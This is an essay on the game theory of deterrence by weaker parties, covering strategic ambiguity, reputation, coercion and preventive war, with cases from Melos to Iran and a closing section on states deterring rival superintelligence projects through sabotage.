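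A state can also create suspicion deliberately. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a small state that may have built advanced weapons. Inspectors could establish the truth with certainty, but the state can refuse to admit them. A big power then decides whether to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish three kinds of big power. A dove doesn't want to attack even an unarmed state, while a hawk attacks whether the state is armed or not. An opportunist attacks a state it knows to be unarmed, but doesn't attack an armed one unless it thinks the state's leader is reckless.

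Suppose that the weapons would do 100 units of harm to an attacker and that a state that refuses inspections has a 40% chance of being armed. The expected harm from attacking it is then 40 units.

| Big power's gain from attacking, before any harm | State known to be unarmed | State known to be armed | State that refuses inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (dove) | holds back | holds back | holds back |
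| 20 (cautious opportunist) | attacks | holds back | holds back |
| 60 (bold opportunist) | attacks | holds back | attacks |
| 120 (hawk) | attacks | attacks | attacks |

When opportunists are unsure whether a state is armed, cautious ones will leave it alone even if it has no weapons. But a bold one may attack an armed state that it would have left alone if it had seen proof of the weapons.

Doubt also changes how much a state gains by arming. If the four big powers in the table are equally likely, a state that admits inspectors can cut its chance of being attacked from 75% to 25% by arming. If it refuses them, the chance is 50% whether or not it arms, so weapons help only once an attack has begun. When weapons are expensive enough, the small state in the model therefore arms less often if it can hide whether it is armed. The big power may then be better off without inspections, contrary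 to the usual view that they make the world safer. Some states must still arm, or big powers would realise that the refusals were bluffs.

In the model, an armed state may have reason to hide its weapons. There is a small chance that its leader is reckless and might share them with terrorists. If armed states normally stay silent, a big power may take a sudden revelation as a sign of recklessness and attack. This result depends on how the big power interprets an act it didn't expect. The model also has an equilibrium in which armed states always reveal their weapons, so it shows only that ambiguity can last once it is established.

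Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may deter its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. They also quote a North Korean vice foreign minister, who told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported back that it had nuclear weapons.

The big power in the model can also send messages, but a friendly message does not reassure the small state much, because both doves and hawks send one. Both have already decided whether to attack, so neither needs inspections, and both would like the small state to stay unarmed. Only some of the opportunists demand inspections, because they want to know whether it is safe to attack.

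Doubt about whether a state is armed is most dangerous when the big power fears the weapons more than it wants a prize. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed state alone but attack an armed one. Suppose such a power would lose 10 by attacking an unarmed state and 110 by attacking an armed one, but expects to lose 200 if it leaves an armed one alone. It attacks if it thinks the state is more than 10% likely to be armed. The tough dove therefore attacks at 40%, the same level of suspicion that deterred the cautious opportunist.

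A state may face one enemy that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models this situation. In the model, ambiguity about the state's military capacity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is.

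### Iraq before 2003

Many people have seen Saddam Hussein's Iraq as being in this position, facing Iran, which would exploit weakness, and the United States, which feared strength. Iraq had chemical weapons in the 1980s and used them against Iranian troops and its own people. By the end of the 1990s it had none. The United States invaded in 2003, saying Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

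According to Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), a summary of a Pentagon study, Saddam wanted others in the region to think he had weapons of mass destruction. He decided to cooperate fully with inspectors only in the last months before the war, when he had lied so often that nobody believed him. The study drew on interviews with dozens of captured Iraqi leaders and hundreds of thousands of official documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. Baliga and Sjöström cite the study's finding that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

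Later research has cast doubt on this story. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no such strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim and said that Western media reports had influenced him. In the late 1990s, Saddam told his own officials that they had nothing left, "not even one screw". He could still have been bluffing foreigners, but that seems unlikely because his government had been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons.

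Helfont describes other reasons why Iraq looked guilty. It first hid some weapons from the inspectors. After they caught it lying, it destroyed the rest in secret and kept no records, so it could not easily prove they were gone. Saddam had also given the job of hiding them to the Special Security Organization, which protected him against coups. To explain the earlier deception, he would have had to open that agency to inspectors. American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and was trying to overthrow him. That risk could explain why he refused to remove all doubt even if he wasn't trying to deter Iran.

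In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) shows that Iraq had little to gain by cooperating. Further revelations and continued denial both made it unlikely that other countries would lift their sanctions. Lower-level officials also didn't reliably carry out their leaders' instructions, so the government contradicted itself.

Iraq is therefore a poor example of a state choosing ambiguity, but it shows that unintended doubt can fail to protect a weak state. Whether clear proof would have saved Saddam depends on why the Americans invaded, which scholars still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance.

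If the security school is right, the United States was close to a tough dove, and convincing proof that the weapons were gone might have prevented the war. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva supports the security school, arguing that the main motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. On the hegemony school's account, the United States was closer to a hawk, so proof would have made little difference.

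### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

An attacker can also underestimate costs that nobody has hidden. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and sent a large force towards Kyiv. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in its east since 2014, and the size of its army was publicly known. The Russians failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area around it within about six weeks.

Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, and colleagues reconstructed the Russian plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They concluded that Russia intended to complete the invasion in ten days, occupy the country and be ready to annex it by August. The plan had no fallback if a rapid advance failed. Much of their evidence came from Ukraine's General Staff, which is not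 a neutral source, but Russia's lack of preparation for a long war fits their account.

Russia misjudged its chance of success (p in the inequality) and the cost of fighting (f), rather than retaliation. The attacker in the running example expected to gain 90 before counting retaliation. If its true chance of winning had been 50% and the fighting had cost 150, it should have expected to lose 100.

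Ukraine might have found this mistake hard to correct even if it had tried. As Slantchev observes, it is usually easier to see a country's military capabilities than its will to use them. An invader can count tanks from satellite photographs, but it has to guess whether soldiers and officials will stay at their posts. Even a correct estimate might not have deterred Russia, since it kept fighting for years after its original plan failed. That is weak evidence, though, because a government may find it harder to abandon a war than not to start one.

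### Cyberattacks that work only once

A country that threatens a cyberattack faces an extreme version of the choice between showing its means of harm and hiding them. Such attacks often depend on a software flaw that the target doesn't know about. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, point out that demonstrating the attack makes it ineffective. If a country proves that it can shut down a rival's power grid, the rival can find the flaw and repair it. The proof therefore pushes q in the inequality, the chance that the means of harm survive, towards zero.

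A country with several secret ways to exploit a rival's flaws could reveal one to show that it is good at finding them. The rival would repair that flaw but still have to worry about others. A weak party with only one or two such methods would give up much of what it has, and a rival may decide that it has just seen the best one.

Welburn and colleagues ask whether a country can deter attacks merely by claiming it can retaliate. In their model, a defender has either a high or a low capability and can claim either one without penalty, so the attacker can't take the claim at face value. But in some equilibria, these claims are partly reliable and still reduce the chance of attack.

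In another equilibrium, the defender does better by making claims that encourage attacks. This is partly because it can't be sure when its rival has attacked, and it is worse off if it retaliates by mistake. Suppose its alarm goes off in 90% of attacks and also 10% of the time when there is no attack. Half of the alarms are real if the rival attacks 10% of the time, and 90% are real if it attacks 50% of the time. The defender can also use its claims to draw attacks when its own capability is high.

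This result holds only if the defender gains something by retaliating correctly, such as by stopping an attack already under way. A weaker party that would ruin itself by retaliating has no such gain, so it has no reason to invite attacks.

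## Reputation on both sides

The examples so far have mostly treated an attack as a single event, after which a weaker party gains nothing by hitting back at a loss. Hitting back at a loss can be worthwhile if the attacker may return or others are watching. Suppose a stronger party seizes something worth 10, and the weaker party would lose another 15 by hitting back. If there would be no further attacks either way, the weaker party does better to submit. But if hitting back prevents two more seizures of 10, the weaker party loses 15 to avoid losing 20.

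This seems like common sense, but game theorists found it surprisingly hard to justify.

### The chain-store paradox

In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a company with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the company can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The table gives one set of payoffs that fits the story.

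| | Company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival opens, company shares the market | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rival opens, company starts a price war | −1 | −0.5 |

In the 20th and last town, the company has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, knowing this, opens. In the 19th town, the company knows that the last rival will open whatever happens now, so it gains nothing by fighting there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every rival opens and the company never fights, even though most people would expect it to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

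Even if the company had fought 19 price wars in a row, the 20th rival would still expect it to share. Selten thought no sensible manager would behave this way. In an earlier version, *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), he called the gap between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing" and suggested that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

A weaker party facing a long series of small seizures is in the company's position. It wants to punish the first few, but an attacker who reasons backwards from the last seizure will ignore the punishment.

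### How a small doubt restores deterrence

In Selten's model, the rivals know exactly what the company wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, change only this assumption, so that the rivals think there is a small chance the company is tough. A tough company enjoys price wars and will fight every time. An ordinary company can then fight to look tough.

With the payoffs above, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. Their solution again starts from the end:

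1. In the last town, an ordinary company shares the market. The rival stays out only if it thinks the company is more than 50% likely to be tough.
2. With two towns left, an ordinary company may gain by fighting, because a price war could keep the last rival out. Suppose the chance that the company is tough is 25%, and that an ordinary company would fight a third of the time. The total chance of a price war is then 25% plus a third of 75%, or 50%. Half of all price wars would come from tough companies, so after seeing one, the last rival would put the chance of toughness at 50% and might stay out. A doubt of 25% is therefore enough to make the rival in this town hesitate.
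3. Each extra town halves the doubt that is needed. It is 12.5% with three towns left, about 6% with four and about 0.1% with ten.

If the company shares the market even once, everyone knows that it is ordinary and all the remaining rivals open. An ordinary company with many towns still to protect would therefore certainly fight, so nobody challenges it. If rivals initially see a 10% chance that the company is tough, they all stay out until three towns remain. The next rival opens because the chance of a price war has fallen to 40%. If the company fights that rival, the others raise their estimate that it is tough to 25%. With 100 towns and an initial chance of one in a thousand that the company is tough, the first 91 rivals stay out without the company having to fight a price war.

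Kreps and Wilson add that the rivals don't need to have this doubt themselves. A rival who knows that the company is ordinary can still fear that it will fight to impress the others, as long as that rival isn't sure the others know it too.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result by assuming a different kind of doubt about the company. In their model, rivals believe there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more to a company that can use it more often and cares more about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with the payoffs above, an ordinary company gives way at the first challenge if it values each encounter less than a third as much as the one before.

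The company can survive many fights. The weaker party in the earlier example would have lost everything by retaliating, leaving nothing for a reputation to protect. So reputation mainly supports small responses to small seizures, where a threat of all-out retaliation is hardest to believe.

The challenger may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the same two parties meet repeatedly and each suspects that the other may be tough. Whichever gives way first shows that it is not tough and loses most of the encounters that follow. Suppose ten encounters remain. The defender loses 1 by fighting again but gains about 20 if the challenger then gives up, so it should continue if the chance of that is more than 5%. The challenger loses 0.5 by continuing and could gain about 5, so it needs a 10% chance. Both can keep fighting for a long time, each hoping that the other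 is about to stop, even though both expect to lose in the short run.

### When a stronger party has an audience

Milgrom and Roberts were mainly interested in whether a dominant firm would deliberately lose money to hurt a small newcomer. They argue that this can be rational if other newcomers are watching. Many economists had thought it irrational, since the firm could earn more by sharing the market. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though they admit it is hard to tell whether the lines were trying to deter later competitors.

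A state can reason in the same way. Suppose that attacking a small neighbour would, on its own, leave a stronger party with a net loss of 20, but that each onlooker who sees the attack would then make it a concession worth 3. Six onlookers would concede 18 in total, so the stronger party would still lose 2. A seventh would raise the total to 21 and give it a net gain of 1.

These concessions add to the prize, V, in the inequality. If 50 onlookers would each concede 3, the weaker party has to make the attack cost 150 more than it would need to with no onlookers. Having nothing worth taking doesn't protect it either, because the stronger party is after what the onlookers have.

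Only concessions caused by the attack should count. If half the onlookers would have yielded anyway, the stronger party needs 14 of them instead of seven. Some onlookers may instead arm themselves or join an enemy. If eight out of ten onlookers make concessions worth 3 each and the other two turn hostile and do 3 in harm each, the stronger party gains a net 18 from them, less than the 20 it lost.

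### The Melian dialogue

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island settled by Spartans that had tried to stay neutral. The historian Thucydides describes Athenian envoys meeting the island's leaders and telling them to submit and pay tribute. He composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how an Athenian of the time understood the problem than of what the envoys said.

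The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they say matters only between equals. When the Melians offer to be friendly neutrals, the Athenians reply that their subjects would take such a friendship as a sign of weakness and think Melos had stayed free because Athens was afraid to attack it. They add that defiance by a weak island is especially dangerous to a naval empire. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, cites this as an early example of the view that leniency erodes a state's reputation.

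The Melians answer on the same terms, asking whether Athens's subjects really can't tell a neutral island from a rebellious colony. They warn that other neutrals will see what happens to Melos, expect to be next and become enemies of Athens. They add that Athens may itself be defeated one day and will then want the mercy it now refuses others.

The Athenians say they will take that risk. They fear the islanders and their own resentful subjects, who might act recklessly. They aren't worried about the neutral mainland states, which feel secure and will be slow to prepare.

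The Melians then argue that if Athens will risk so much to keep its empire, and its subjects so much to escape it, people who are still free would be cowards to submit without a fight. They add that war is uncertain and that the gods or the Spartans might help. The Athenians reply that the Melians' survival is at stake rather than their honour, and that the Spartans help others only when it is safe and in their interest.

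Much of the disagreement is about how many onlookers would yield and how many would turn hostile. I think the warning about neutrals is the Melians' best argument.

The Melians refused, and Sparta sent no help. After a siege the island surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Nobody knows how many cities this deterred from revolting. But when Athens lost a large fleet in Sicily three years later, Chios and other important allies soon revolted. Fear of Athenian ruthlessness evidently wasn't enough to keep them loyal once they doubted that Athens was still strong.

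### Goliath's curse

Weak states often refuse to give in to strong states' threats, even though strong states can profit by making examples of those who resist. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused.

| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
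| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Sechser (2010) had already proposed an explanation based on the target's reputation. *Goliath's Curse* argues that a target loses what it hands over when it gives in to an aggressor, and also shows that it can be pressured.

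Suppose a great power demands something worth 10 to a weaker state. The weaker state would lose 40 by fighting, but a war would end the demands. If it expected no further demands, it would concede. But suppose it thinks each concession has an 80% chance of bringing another demand for 10. Then it would lose on average 50 by conceding every time, or 42 by conceding now and fighting over the next demand. It does better to fight at once and lose 40.

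The great power could avoid this war by offering something worth 3 in return, which would bring the weaker state's loss from conceding now down to 39. But if it believes the weaker state expects only a 50% chance of another demand, it will think the weaker state would lose just 20 by conceding, and will see no need to offer anything. Sechser argues that powerful challengers are especially likely to make this mistake.

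Sechser's main case is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a border further from Leningrad, and offered a larger but emptier piece of Soviet territory in exchange. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking whether the Finns would perhaps give up this island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were testing how far they could be pushed, and refused to go along with it.

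The Soviet Union invaded Finland in November and lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in little more than three months. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. The Finns therefore had good reason to doubt that a concession would be the last. *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (Sechser, 2022) compares their resistance with Ukraine's, which also followed a failed campaign of Russian threats.

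Strong states' threats may also fail more often because strong states demand more. Suppose a challenger has a 60% chance of winning a war over something worth 100. The target would lose either 10 or 30 by fighting, with equal probability, and the challenger doesn't know which. Any target will accept a demand for 70, but only one that would lose 30 will accept a demand for 90. If the challenger would lose 20 by fighting, demanding 90 would yield 65 on average, so it demands 70 and always succeeds. If it would lose only 4, demanding 90 would yield 73 on average, so it demands 90 and half its threats fail. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* reaches the same general conclusion, that power encourages riskier demands.

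The figures in the table can't show which of these explanations is right, because they don't adjust for the size of the demand or anything else. A post on Duck of Minerva objects that, read literally, the data would imply that military weakness helps a state coerce others. Sechser's dataset includes only explicit demands, so, like the records of unequal wars, it probably misses the easiest victories of the strong.

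Strong states also have particular trouble giving the assurance that Schelling argued a threat needs. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. According to a summary of the paper, their evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China.

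This makes an attack like the one on Melos risky for the attacker. It shows onlookers that resistance is dangerous, but it gives them a reason to resist unless they believe they will be safe if they submit.

### When giving way preserves strength

Treisman thinks the usual case against appeasement leaves out the losses from fighting. A state that fights one challenger to protect its reputation may be too weak afterwards to deter the next.

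In his model, a government faces two provinces, each of which can refuse to pay its taxes. Suppose the taxes are worth 15 per province and a fight costs each side 10. A government strong enough to win gains 5 by fighting the first province. But the fight weakens it so much that it could recover only 7.5 from the second, which is less than the 10 that another fight would cost. The second province sees this and refuses to pay as well, so the government ends up with 5.

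If a strong government gives way to the first province, it still has enough strength to make a fight with the second worthwhile. The second province pays if it thinks the government is at least 60% likely to be able to win, and the government ends up with 15. A government too weak to win any fight can also give way to the first province, so the second province can't tell from this whether the government is weak.

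Treisman argues that Britain slowed the breakup of its empire by appeasing selectively, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its own decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the cost. He also notes that Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will face further demands, but limited this warning to rulers with a single enemy. Machiavelli thought a ruler with several enemies might be wiser to give some possessions to one of them.

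On this view, observers should learn little from a concession made in different circumstances. Treisman finds it plausible, as Margaret Thatcher said, that losing the Falkland Islands could have encouraged challenges to Britain in Gibraltar or Belize, because the stakes there were similar. He is less convinced by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility worldwide depended on Nicaragua. He also reports that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that other states conclude a country lacks resolve when it does not fight.

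The political scientist Barbara Walter found better evidence that reputation matters in disputes inside countries. In *Building Reputation* (2006), she found that governments were less likely to accommodate an ethnic group seeking autonomy or independence when many other groups in the country might make similar demands, and when the land at stake in those future disputes was more valuable. In a companion article, she found that groups were more likely to make such demands if the government had already given way to another.

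Her cases are close to ideal for testing whether reputation matters, since the same government faces similar demands from groups that can all see what it does. They don't show that fighting was wise, and a government that is running out of soldiers may still do better to follow Treisman's advice. His argument is less useful to a weak state like Finland, whose main danger is that the same power will return. Giving way can buy such a state time, but saving its strength is pointless if each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Treisman accepts that giving way is never rational when the challenger means to destroy its victim in one go.

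### Revenge and honour

People who can't rely on police or courts have a similar reason to respond to small wrongs. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that herding peoples often value a reputation for violence because a thief can steal all of a family's wealth in one night. They think settlers from such societies brought this attitude to the American South, where it outlasted the conditions that made it useful.

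In one experiment at the University of Michigan, a man bumped into some male students and swore at them. Each student, whether or not he had been insulted, then walked down a narrow corridor towards a very large man who wasn't going to step aside. Southern students who had not been insulted gave way at about 108 inches (2.7 metres), while those who had been insulted kept going until they were about 37 inches (0.9 metres) away. The insult made little difference to when northerners gave way. This supports a lasting cultural difference, but provides little evidence about whether herding caused it.

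Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that natural selection favoured the desire for revenge because it deterred both the original offender and anyone watching. This would help explain why people retaliate more readily in front of an audience and where the anger that makes a threat believable comes from. But the same desire can turn a quarrel into a feud when two men both need to look tough, which is the situation Kreps and Wilson's second model describes.

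### Final and unseen encounters

A reputation is useful only if there will be another encounter and somebody will remember this one. It helps if the parties don't know how many encounters are left, because Selten's argument starts from a known last town. But an attack that would destroy the weaker party is its last encounter. The Melians could not have benefited from a reputation for resistance, although other islands might have.

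If nobody learns of the attack that loses 20, no onlooker yields anything, and the stronger party has no reason to make it. A weaker party that nobody is watching is therefore safer from an attacker that wants to set an example, but in more danger from one that wants what it has, because that attacker can take it without frightening its other neighbours or losing a reputation for restraint. If a stronger party could attack all the onlookers at the same time, it would not need to consider anyone's opinion.

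## Attacks made before the balance of power shifts

Most of the parties described so far stayed about as strong as they were at the start. When a large change in relative strength is coming, the side that expects to lose from it may attack before it happens, even if the other side has not provoked it and both would prefer peace.

### Why the two sides don't simply settle

As Baliga and Sjöström's survey showed, two sides can usually do better by dividing what they dispute according to their strength than by fighting over it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments still go to war. Even if the attacker expected to gain more than it lost, that doesn't explain the war, because it would have done better still by getting the same thing without fighting.

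Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. The stronger side has a 90% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. On average, fighting is worth 80 to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker one, so any settlement that gives the stronger side between 80 and 100 leaves neither worse off than a war would. The range of possible settlements is as wide as the two sides' costs combined, however unequal the sides are in strength.

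Fearon finds two good explanations for why states might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, as China hid its army in Korea. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some settlement to war but at least one would have reason to break it. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, because states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.

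A large advantage from striking first creates one kind of commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, so neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot first won't be alive to retaliate.

In the example, suppose the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 60% if the weaker side does. Striking first is then worth 80 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker one. No division of 100 can give both sides that much, so at least one of them will always be tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

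### How a coming shift in power prevents a settlement

Fearon thinks preventive attacks, made because the other side is growing stronger, have been more common. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Suppose the dispute now lasts for two periods, with 100 at stake in each. A war has a one-time cost of 10 for each side and settles the dispute for both periods. The stronger side would have a 0.9 probability of winning a war in the first period, but only 0.5 in the second.

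If the stronger side attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170. To prevent the attack, the weaker side can let it have all 100 in the first period. But in the second period the weaker side could get 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 by fighting, so it won't accept less than that, which leaves at most 60 for the stronger side. The best peaceful terms are therefore worth 160 to the stronger side, so it attacks.

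| | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 170 | 10 |
| Best peaceful terms for the stronger side | 160 | 40 |
| A binding deal that both prefer to war | 180 | 20 |

The deal in the last row would leave each side 10 better off than a war would. But the weaker side would have to accept 20 in the second period, even though it could get 40 by fighting then. It would promise this now but break the promise later, and the stronger side knows that.

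Both sides in this example agree about how strong they are and understand each other's aims, and the stronger side doesn't have to fear an attack. Fearon says a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more of the world's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power over the United States.

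The stronger side would not attack if the shift were smaller, leaving it a later chance of winning above 0.6, or if a war cost each side more than 15. But a longer future makes peace much harder, because each side bears the cost of war only once while the loss of strength lasts. With ten periods instead of two, attacking now is worth 890 to the stronger side and the best peaceful terms only 560, so it would attack even if a war cost each side 170.

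Fearon's own model has no last period. In it, the declining side attacks if

**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to the declining side as a multiple of what is at stake in one period, and δ is how much each side values the next period compared with this one. If both sides care a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and (1 − δ)² is tiny, so the cost of war has little effect on the decision.

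The rising side can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. In the two-period example, it could keep the stronger side's later chance of winning at 0.65. Peace would then be worth up to 175 to the stronger side, and the rising side would get 25 instead of the 10 it can expect from a war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When a state gained territory, it let its rivals gain some too.

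Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes, including the one that arises from striking first, share the same basic mechanism. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Fearon's theory is therefore more useful for recognising dangerous periods than for predicting attacks.

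### Before a deterrent is ready

A weaker party that starts to build a deterrent is itself shifting the balance of power. In the running example, an attacker would gain 90 by attacking an unarmed victim. Suppose leaving the victim alone is worth 95 to the stronger party, perhaps because the two trade. The stronger party then has no reason to attack. If the victim acquires a weapon, it can insist on better terms, and leaving it alone will be worth only 50 to the stronger party.

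A stronger party with one last chance to attack will take it if it thinks the weapons programme has more than an 11% chance of success, and in that case a programme meant to prevent an attack causes one. The danger is probably greatest late in the programme, because a stronger party that can follow its progress has reason to wait in case the programme fails or a deal ends it.

North Korea avoided attack while it was developing nuclear weapons partly because it could already do a lot of harm. In 1994 the American government considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital. The United States instead made a deal with North Korea to freeze the reactor. After the deal broke down, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Its alliance with China probably also protected it,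 as did the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which kept the United States busy.

Iraq had no comparable protection. Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Iraq then secretly tried to enrich uranium. In 1990, Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, which started a confrontation with the United States before he had a nuclear weapon to deter it. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had progressed only after the Gulf War of 1991. They dismantled it, but the United States remained suspicious.

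For years Iran was close to being able to build a nuclear bomb but did not build one. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb needs about 90%, and a 2015 agreement had set a limit of 3.67%. Iran's missiles and the rockets of its Lebanese ally Hezbollah gave it some of the protection that artillery gave North Korea, but Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024.

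In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. In late February 2026 they started a second war, which President Trump has long insisted was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The fighting wound down in April, but The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that negotiations over limits on the nuclear programme had made no progress by mid-November.

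The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also made its programme harder to monitor. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the first campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen. The inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites and can't verify where the uranium is. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

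Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. Inspections could show that Iran isn't building a weapon, but they could also help an attacker choose targets. Keeping the inspectors out protects whatever is left of its nuclear program, but gives its enemies more reason to suspect that it is building a weapon.

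A weaker party can also offer to trade away its programme. It then faces its own commitment problem, because the stronger party may break the deal once the weaker one has disarmed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

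### When a rival is about to move out of reach

The side that fears losing power can also be the weaker one. Suppose that in the ten-period example, the weaker party will have no chance of winning a war from the second period onwards. Under peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period and 10 in total after that, because the stronger side could then take everything at a cost of 10. If it wins a war now, it keeps all 1,000, so it does better to fight if its chance of winning is above 12%.

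*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task). It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. However, a state that is falling behind may not need to win a war if it can stop the leader's project by sabotage.

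In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or build a working missile defence, and so dominate everyone else. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would fear both outcomes and would sabotage the project before it was complete, so a government that foresaw this would have little to gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

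A rival could start by spying on the developers. It could then secretly tamper with training data or chips, so that training goes wrong for no obvious reason. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would not protect it well, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Construction could take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

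Most of this is deterrence by denial, since it makes the project less likely to succeed. To keep it stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to:

- make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war;
- put large data centres far from cities;
- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments;
- allow enough inspection to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service;
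- leave their data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, accepts that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence, but doubts that MAIM would be stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence:

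1. The other side can't do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can tell when someone crosses it.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Others believe it is able to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

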